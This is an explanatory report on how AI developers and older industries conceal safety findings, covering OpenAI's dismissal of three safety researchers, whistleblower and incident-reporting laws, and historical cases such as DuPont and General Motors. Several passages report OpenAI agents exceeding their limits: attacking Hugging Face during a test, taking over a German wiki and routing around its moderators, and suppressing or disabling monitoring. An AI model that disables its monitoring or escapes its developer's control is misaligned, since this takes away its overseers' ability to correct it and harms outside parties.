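On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's side of it. Wang had helped run the programme that writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

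*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused the safety team members it fired of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The company later cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

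The researchers replied on October 8 by publishing a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026). Each also posted an account of events on X.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing. |
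| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety groups, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared company secrets, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material. |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove it, opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. |

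Balesni had been working with other developers on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable enough to monitor. According to the letter, board members and top executives knew about this work, and he understood that senior people supported it. The three also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on September 1 about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. They argued that the article had damaged their efforts. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

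OpenAI's explanations do not fully match. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the dismissals with METR. It told NPR that all three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The second statement implies that this work was at least part of the problem. METR declined to comment.

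Outsiders still don't know what information the researchers shared, who received it or which rule they broke. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, OpenAI had an ordinary security reason to object, because such details could help a thief or a competitor. But an evaluator investigating how agents escaped OpenAI's controls might need to understand that infrastructure.

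Representative Greg Casar, who had already pressed OpenAI over the wiki, wrote that it looked as if the company was firing whistleblowers. The researchers, however, say they stayed within the bounds of their jobs, not that they broke the rules to expose a danger. The law may offer little protection in either case. In their letter, they do not identify any finding that OpenAI was trying to hide, and METR's report on Hugging Face had come out five weeks earlier.

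The evidence therefore doesn't show that OpenAI dismissed the three to suppress research. The company probably did find conduct that it considered a violation, since the reasons it gave Wang were unrelated to METR and she agrees that she opened the email. It hasn't explained why the conduct deserved immediate dismissal instead of a warning. Wang's requests to the IT department and Balesni's messages to his managers should still exist, and could settle some of the disagreement. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three directly if it had specific concerns, but predicted that it wouldn't.

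The similarity to Aschenbrenner's case also counts slightly against OpenAI. In both cases the company cited its information rules, the material had gone to outside safety researchers, and the people dismissed believed the rules were a pretext. But a company with strict secrecy rules and many safety researchers who talk to outsiders would have such cases even if it did not want to silence anyone.

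### The effect on colleagues

The researchers worried that the dismissals would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders. They wrote that if conduct that was normal last month now justifies dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They also worried that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR or limit what evaluators see. Altman had promised on September 12 to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.

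OpenAI answered that it still intended to bring in evaluators and that it agreed with the researchers' recommendations. A research leader told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". Even if the memo was sincere, it may not reassure staff. At General Motors, employees stopped taking notes simply because they believed the lawyers didn't want them to. OpenAI staff who don't know what Korbak did wrong will probably avoid work that resembles his.

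Employees' fear of speaking is hard to measure from outside the company, since frightened people are unlikely to give interviews about it. This fear may lead to more anonymous leaks. If an employee thinks that talking to METR through official channels is dangerous, a journalist who promises anonymity may look safer. The company would then be unable to supervise what the employee discloses.

The most useful remedy is a clear written rule on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, as the three researchers requested. It would protect careful employees and make a justified dismissal much easier to defend.

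### What keeps staff quiet

Unvested equity is the most common pressure on staff. A researcher with $2 million in vested shares and $3 million due to vest over the next three years would lose the $3 million by leaving, although a rival may offer a similar grant to recruit them. A rival is much less likely to do that for someone known for leaking. Being able to change jobs easily therefore protects people who object internally and then leave quietly more than it protects people who go public.

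Owning shares also gives employees a reason to dislike bad news about their company. Huamani noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, and a damaging disclosure then could reduce the value of colleagues' shares.

Anonymity offers less protection than it used to. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a special version of ChatGPT that compared news stories containing leaks with staff emails, documents and internal Slack messages to identify which employees had seen the leaked information.

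An invented example shows how far this could narrow the search for a leaker. A company has 5,000 staff, and a news story contains details from three internal documents, each of which 250 people have opened. If people opened documents at random, on average fewer than one person would have opened all three. Colleagues on one team tend to read the same things, so the real number would be higher, but it might still be only a dozen. A leaker can reduce the risk of being identified by giving the journalist less detail, though this makes the story less useful to the public.

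Companies can also limit who learns a secret. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", under which only staff admitted to a project may discuss it in shared offices. OpenAI was worried about espionage, which is reasonable given how valuable its models are. But the rule also means that fewer employees would know if a project produced an alarming result. Meta's closure of its internal research groups after the Haugen leak had a similar effect.

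Staff loyalty is hard to measure. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Many had money at stake because the company was arranging a sale of staff shares, but many also believed in its leaders. Staff who joined out of concern for safety may be especially reluctant to embarrass a developer they consider more careful than its rivals, because they may believe a scandal would only help less careful companies.

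### Research that fewer people see

The *Pacing the Frontier* signatories wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Staff at AI developers have been useful to the public mainly because so many of them know what is going on, and automation could reduce that number. If three people supervising AI agents replaced a team of 30, the chance of a leak in the earlier calculation would fall from 14% to 1.5%.

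Safety investigations already rely partly on AI to read transcripts, as in Anthropic's search for unauthorised internet access and METR's work at OpenAI. People checked the results but could not have read all the material. An employee may never learn of an incident that an AI agent classified as unimportant.

Developers can save every step that an agent takes, and an investigator who obtained those transcripts could learn more than the tobacco plaintiffs learned from the papers that survived. Agents can also reveal things by mistake, as OpenAI's did when they uploaded a workbook to public websites. Neither helps much if the company can delete the transcripts, or if nobody outside the company has the right to ask for them.

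## Laws that protect or require disclosure at AI developers

California, the European Union and New York have passed laws that give officials some right to learn what AI developers know about their models' risks. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027, and Congress does not appear to have passed an equivalent. Most of the information goes to governments rather than the public. Whistleblower laws generally protect employees who report to the government or inside the company, but not those who go to the press or a private safety group.

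### Whom California protects

California's 2025 Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law forbids these companies to punish a "covered employee" for reporting certain dangers, or to use a contract to prevent such a report. Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities probably qualifies. An engineer who comes across the results while training the next model probably doesn't, and neither does a contractor. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Other employees can still use California's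 general whistleblower law, but it covers only reports of lawbreaking, so it doesn't protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

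SB 53's "single incident" requirement excludes most of the harms that companies hid in the older cases. Cigarettes and asbestos killed far more than 50 people, but not in a single incident. An employee with evidence that a chatbot worsens some teenagers' depression would probably have no protection under the law.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures only when the danger reaches the catastrophic threshold, but it overlooks that employees can also report violations of the law itself. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. So an employee who knows that a system card misreports a bioweapons test can report a violation without showing that the model is likely to kill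 anyone.

The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. An employee who sues for retaliation must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Judges can block the punishment while the case continues, and must consider how the punishment would affect colleagues' willingness to speak.

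### Which incidents California wants to hear about

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of incident count:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and a person dies or gets hurt.
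- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or gets hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour do not count.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the last category could apply. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, not one designed to make them deceive the company, so OpenAI may have had to report the attack. The case for having to report the posts on the German wiki is weaker, because posts on an obscure website do little to raise the risk of a catastrophe.

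Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported either incident, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. The legislature was concerned that the reports could help attackers or compromise the response to an incident. The office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, but customers learn nothing from the reports that would help them choose between developers.

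The law also does not define when a company has "discovered" an incident. An engineer might find a wiki full of agents' posts in June, and the people who file reports might not hear about it until August. The same problem arose with General Motors' ignition switch.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A company that makes no such assessment has nothing to send. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for assessing risks, but this is a weak defence against strategic ignorance because the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

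In an early dispute over SB 53, a watchdog group alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the commitments in its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

### The European Union's rules

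The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

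The EU AI Act's main advantage over SB 53 is its duty to test. In the earlier example of a company with a harmful product, a duty to disclose did not make the company test, but a duty to test backed by a penalty could. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

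The Hugging Face attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. If OpenAI had understood what its agents had done by the time the activity ended on July 13, it would have had until July 18 to report the attack. It announced its role publicly on July 21. But the code may not cover an unreleased model in an internal test. Constantin also notes that reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, not the public. The wiki incident did too little measurable harm to fit the code well.

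Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers staff, contractors and former employees. They can report inside the company or to an authority, and the AI Office has had an online channel for anonymous reports since November 2025.

Unlike SB 53, the directive sometimes protects people who go to the press. They qualify if they have already reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. They also qualify if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or be unlikely to succeed. But the information must concern a breach of the law. A researcher in San Francisco could send a report to the AI Office but would struggle to enforce European employment rights against an American employer.

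### New York and Congress

New York's governor signed the first version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act defines catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents as SB 53's reporting rules do, but it has a better rule for when the reporting period begins. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or of learning enough facts to reasonably believe that it did. A company therefore cannot delay reporting by putting off its formal conclusion, as General Motors did when it kept the switch off its recall committee's agenda.

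| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days from awareness, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

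The RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause. New York's general labour law partly makes up for this by protecting employees who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law is being broken. Sayidali and colleagues point out that most other states protect only reports of legal violations.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI workers who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresees that a model will break out of its test environment and warns a government body. It is unclear whether current federal law would protect that employee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical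 wording as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

Congress may also override the state laws. A draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would override them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Illinois had just passed its own frontier-model safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it as written, preferring a narrower override and somewhat stronger federal powers.

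The same two representatives introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on July 23, and the House sent it to committee. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on developers and override state AI laws. Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals by early December 2026. SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law, so an override could remove California's protections for staff unless Congress replaced them.

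### Taking a finding to an outside evaluator

Suppose a safety researcher in California discovers that an unreleased model switched off its own monitoring during internal use, and the researcher's managers decide to tell no one. The researcher shows the transcripts to an outside evaluator without permission, because the evaluator can judge how dangerous the behaviour is. The company then fires the researcher.

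SB 53 would probably protect the researcher if the transcripts had gone to the attorney general. It doesn't if they went to the evaluator.

| Who receives the finding | SB 53, for covered employees | Proposed federal whistleblower bill | EU directive, for breaches of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| The government | Protected, if the attorney general or a federal authority | Protected | Protected, if the authority is responsible for the matter |
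| An outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Generally not protected |
| A journalist | Not protected | Not protected | Protected in some cases |

After OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers in October 2026, Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, wrote that he knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations, Nolan reported. In Bullock's opinion, a law "probably shouldn't" protect them. He added that this did not make the dismissals right, and that he would withhold judgement until he knew what the researchers had shared.

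Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which companies agreed to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", so a court probably can't enforce it. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) sided with the researchers in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, arguing that under such a voluntary system a developer "shares only what it wants and hides the rest".

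Bullock's position is sensible as a general rule. A private group does not have a public agency's legal duties, and a law that protected disclosures to any self-described safety organisation would be easy to abuse. For example, an employee could hand over details of a company's defences that would help a thief steal its models. But an attorney general's office may not have anyone who can interpret a transcript, whereas an evaluator does. A narrower rule could protect employees who share safety findings with an evaluator the company has engaged, provided they remove security details.

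Until such a rule exists, the researcher would do better to see a lawyer first. A 2016 federal law protects people from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. That law does not stop the company from firing the researcher, but the lawyer could help the researcher report the finding to the attorney general, and SB 53 protects such reports.

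Staff at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London have somewhat wider rights. British law can protect employees who disclose information to an outsider, even a journalist, if they act reasonably and meet further conditions. Those conditions are looser when the failure they disclose is exceptionally serious.

### What companies promise their own staff

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must send the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation, and share reports every quarter with its directors and officers, except anyone accused in them. It must also tell covered employees about their rights, but it doesn't have to publish its policy.

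OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, five months after the public learned of its exit agreements. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full policy. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of it. Anthropic also promised that any agreement not to criticise the company would leave staff free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the agreement existed, which would rule out the secrecy that did the most harm at OpenAI.

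Outsiders can use published policies to check whether a company's promises are adequate, but not whether it keeps them. OpenAI's policy, for example, did not settle the dispute over the three dismissed researchers. A company could publish how many reports it received each year, how many it upheld and how many of the people who made them still work there. Small numbers might identify people, so it could combine several years.

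### DuPont and the duty to report

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a much older American law, suggests that such laws can fail for decades if nobody checks compliance. It requires a company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. The EPA originally took "immediately" to mean within 15 working days. DuPont used a chemical called C8, or PFOA, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia.

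| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1981 | 3M, which supplied C8, told DuPont that the chemical seemed to have caused eye defects in unborn rats. DuPont tested the blood of pregnant workers and found that at least one had passed C8 to her fetus. |
| 1984 | DuPont found C8 in drinking water near the plant. |
| 1991 | DuPont knew that C8 in a local water supply exceeded its own safety guideline. |
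| March 2001 | Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont for a cattle farmer, sent the EPA documents that he had obtained through discovery. |
| July 2004 | The EPA accused DuPont of failing to report what it knew. |
| December 2005 | DuPont settled for a $10.25 million penalty and $6.25 million in environmental projects, without admitting liability. |

According to the EPA, DuPont therefore withheld its findings for about 20 years after it was first required to report them. The EPA said the penalty was the largest it had ever obtained in an administrative case under a federal environmental law. But Nathaniel Rich reported in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2016 that DuPont had made about $1 billion a year in profit from C8 products, so the whole settlement cost less than a week of that profit.

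DuPont denied that it had broken the law. Its argument had some basis, because finding a chemical in a fetus's blood proves that the fetus was exposed but doesn't prove that it was harmed. The main weakness of such a reporting duty is that the company decides whether its own finding is serious enough to report. AI developers will have to make similar judgements about whether an incident shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk.

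Other companies besides DuPont also kept quiet. In 1991 the EPA offered to cap penalties for companies that handed over studies they should already have reported, and it received more than 10,000. Many companies had evidently been ignoring the law or reading it narrowly, and the cap persuaded them to come forward. A similar offer might bring out old incidents at AI developers, though it would also reward those that had hidden the most.

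The duty was still useful after the lawsuit produced the documents, because it gave the EPA an offence to charge. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay $671 million, about 40 times the EPA settlement, to settle about 3,550 private claims of illness.

California's penalty alone would do little to deter a large developer from concealing an incident. Suppose a company has an annual turnover of $10 billion and would lose $30 million in business by disclosing an incident. California's maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million, so concealment would still be profitable even if the state were certain to find out. The EU's maximum would be $300 million, which would make concealment unprofitable if the chance of discovery were above 10%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, however, so the chance would need to be higher in practice.

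### Government action in 2026

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026 (*Complaint*, 2026). The state's attorney general said the company had suppressed internal safety warnings and deceived users about ChatGPT's dangers, according to Fischer, in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. No court is known to have ruled on these allegations. Suing Altman personally may matter to other executives, because managers who expect to leave before the consequences appear have less reason to hide a risk if a state can sue them too.

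After the Hugging Face attack, a group of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They also told the company to preserve evidence, Constantin reported. Courts can punish a company that deletes relevant records when it expects a lawsuit.

In the week of September 28, the federal government and California both increased the pressure:

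- California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, on September 30.
- The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, Nolan reported.
- OpenAI announced that it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misaligned activity by its agents.

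The timing suggests that the subpoena and federal inquiry may have encouraged the alerts, but OpenAI had also promised more openness after the wiki incident and might have issued them anyway. The inquiry is hard to assess because the agency works mostly in private. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order.

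California sued OpenAI on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the company had misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

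If those figures are right, the public knew of only about a third of the incidents. Some of the others may have been trivial, or OpenAI may have grouped several into one announcement. Still, the comparison suggests that a legal demand can bring out much more than voluntary disclosure does. Representative Greg Casar had asked OpenAI for such a count in August, without a legal demand, and did not receive it.

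The suit rests on California's unfair competition law, which prohibits fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law. Xinhua and the other news reports do not describe a claim for SB 53's own penalties, possibly because SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, while the attack on Hugging Face reached five customer datasets and hurt nobody. Under the unfair competition law, each of the two defendants faces a penalty of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents as one violation, the total would be about $265,000. It could be much higher if the court counted each misleading statement, or each customer who received one. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices.

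OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its new framework for reporting misalignment.

Boone also reported that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosures. In early October the company announced that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It later published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta has a good reason to cite these disclosures if they contradict reassuring claims OpenAI made. But other developers may conclude that publishing a frank report gives states evidence for a lawsuit. A court could reduce this problem by lowering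 the penalty for prompt disclosure.

### Why companies may write less down

Lawsuits can force companies to disclose documents that they have no duty to report. When Elon Musk's case against Altman went to trial in the spring of 2026, a coalition of more than 50 groups wrote that the trial was revealing new evidence about OpenAI's change from a charity to a business (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). The coalition opposes that change, so its reading of the evidence is partisan. The evidence also concerned OpenAI's governance more than the safety of its models, but the public would probably not have seen it without a lawsuit.

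Securities law adds pressure to disclose as AI developers prepare to sell shares to the public. A company going public must describe its material risks, those a reasonable investor would consider important, and investors can sue if it omits something the rules require. The protection is weaker after the sale. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that under the main rule against securities fraud, investors can sue over statements that an omission makes misleading, but not over pure silence. Securities law therefore works better against soft suppression than against a company that says nothing.

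Employees can also report securities fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects them from retaliation and pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties when these exceed $1 million. The commission prohibits agreements that stop people from reporting to it, even at private companies. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had asked the commission to investigate whether OpenAI's staff agreements broke this rule.

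A case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, shows why these laws can also discourage honest memos. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, could have exposed users' private data. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would probably attract regulators' attention. Google kept quiet, and Alphabet told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court, relying partly on the memo, allowed an investor lawsuit to proceed, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

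After a case like that, a cautious lawyer may tell staff to discuss the next flaw by telephone, which would leave as little record as General Motors' safety meetings did. AI developers would find it harder to keep so few records, because engineers need agents' transcripts to fix mistakes.

A developer can still limit what people write about its agents' transcripts, or delete the transcripts on a short schedule before anyone expects a lawsuit. SB 53 does little to prevent this. It requires developers to keep for five years any information they remove from documents the law makes them publish, but it does not generally require them to keep transcripts.

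## How long concealment lasted in these cases, and what ended it

In the older cases, companies' findings stayed hidden for between five and almost fifty years, and lawsuits ended the secrecy more often than anything else. OpenAI's silence about the German wiki lasted about eleven weeks. That contrast probably exaggerates how hard it is for AI developers to keep secrets, because it can't include the secrets they are still keeping.

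| Finding | When insiders had it | When it became public | Time hidden | Who brought it out | Main method of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos: executives' letters about staying quiet | 1935 | 1977–78 | About 42 years | Workers' lawsuits | Asking a trade magazine for silence |
| Asbestos: tumours in Gardner's mice | 1943 | By 1991 | Up to 48 years | Researchers | Sponsors' ownership of the results |
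| Tobacco: nicotine is addictive | 1963 | 1994 | 31 years | A leaker | Public denial and claims of privilege |
| Exxon: fossil fuels will warm the climate | 1977 | 2015 | 38 years | Journalists | Public statements at odds with the research |
| DuPont: C8 reaches the fetus | 1981 | 2001 | 20 years | A farmer's lawsuit | Not reporting to the regulator |
| Tobacco: DeNoble's rats | 1983 | 1994 | 11 years | A member of Congress | Forbidding publication |
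| General Motors: weak ignition switch | 2002 | 2014 | 12 years | A victim's family's lawsuit | Scattered knowledge, then delay |
| Meta: effects of leaving Facebook | 2020 | 2025 | 5 years | School districts' lawsuit | Stopping the study |
| OpenAI: agents on the German wiki | June 2026 | September 2026 | About 11 weeks | Outside researchers | Not announcing it |

General Motors (GM) admitted the facts of its case, and a court found that the tobacco companies had committed fraud. But ExxonMobil, DuPont and Meta have denied wrongdoing, and OpenAI disputes part of the account of the wiki.

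The length of concealment also depends on the date it is counted from. GM's engineer knew in 2002 that the switch was too weak, but the company's investigators linked it to the airbags only in 2012, so that more serious problem stayed secret for less than two years. Exxon published much of its climate research from the early 1980s, but the public did not learn until 2015 how plainly its staff had warned managers.

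Outsiders often learned of the danger long before they learned what the company knew. The Surgeon General concluded in 1988 that nicotine is addictive, and a leak in 1994 showed that Brown & Williamson's lawyer had written the same thing in 1963. The concealment still mattered after 1988 because smokers who sued had to show what the companies had known.

No regulator seems to have uncovered the finding first in any of these cases. The Environmental Protection Agency got DuPont's documents from the farmer's lawyer, and the car safety regulator twice looked at GM's airbag data and decided against a formal investigation.

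### The eleven weeks of the wiki incident

The eleven-week estimate runs from June 21, when internet addresses linked to OpenAI visited the wiki, to September 4, when the researchers and Reuters published. It assumes the visitors understood what they saw. According to the technology site tbreak, agents made a few more edits through early July, so if someone at OpenAI tried to cut them off in June, the attempt was incomplete.

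OpenAI may have told a regulator about the incident before it told the public. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI had sent the European Commission an incident report about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when it arrived. If it arrived before September 4, OpenAI was hiding the incident from the public but not from every authority.

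The agents left plenty of public evidence. Roughly half of their accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", according to Nolan. The wiki's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, and one agent responded by posting directions to a backup page. Yet nobody outside OpenAI appears to have recognised what was happening until late August, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*.

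The other sites that volunteers found after September 4 suggest that the activity on the wiki came in the middle of a longer episode. Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the original researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the new findings pointed to activity both before and after the period covered by the group's first report.

Company insiders confirmed the story, but apparently only after the outside researchers had the evidence. Outside detection can also make staff more willing to talk, because confirming an incident that a reporter can already describe is much easier than revealing one.

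### Only failed concealment is visible

The table includes only concealments that were eventually exposed. It leaves out any company whose hidden findings never came out or that is still hiding them today, so it can't show how often concealment succeeds.

Counting only exposed cases also makes secrets in the newest industry look shorter than they are. Suppose ten AI developers each hide a finding in 2026. One finding comes out after eleven weeks, and the other nine stay hidden for 30 years. In December 2026, an observer would know of one case and conclude that AI developers can keep a secret for about eleven weeks. In 2056, the same observer would calculate an average of 27 years. Secrets at asbestos companies have had 90 years to come out, while those at the largest AI developers have had about ten.

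Lawsuits may also be overrepresented, because they leave a public record of internal documents, which makes a case well enough documented to include. A company that settled with one injured customer and sealed the file would leave historians much less evidence.

### How much corporate fraud stays hidden

Economists have used the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen to try to estimate how much accounting fraud stays hidden. Andersen audited Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. About a fifth of large listed American companies used Andersen at the time and soon had to find a new auditor. The new auditors, journalists and investors had strong reasons to check those companies for similar fraud.

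Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, reasoned that Andersen's clients had probably cheated about as often as other companies. If more old frauds then came to light among them, the difference would show how much fraud normally goes unnoticed. Their estimate is

share of frauds normally detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

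They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Auditors helped expose 21 of them. The published ratio implies that seven were at former Andersen clients (2.0%) and 14 at the other companies (0.6%). The second rate is about 0.29 times the first, so auditors normally expose fewer than a third of such frauds.

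| What they counted | Cases | Share normally detected |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds exposed by auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| Enforcement actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 59 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues trusted the first two measures most, because a new auditor is well placed to find those problems. Their best estimate from combining the two was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. On that basis, about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, since companies almost always settle these cases without admitting anything.

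One of the method's two assumptions is that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues checked eight measures of fraud for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that the clients were more dishonest. They repeated the comparison for frauds exposed from 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, and found no significant difference between the groups.

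The other assumption, that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, is surely false. If it missed some, the normal detection rate is below 33% and more fraud is hidden than the estimate suggests.

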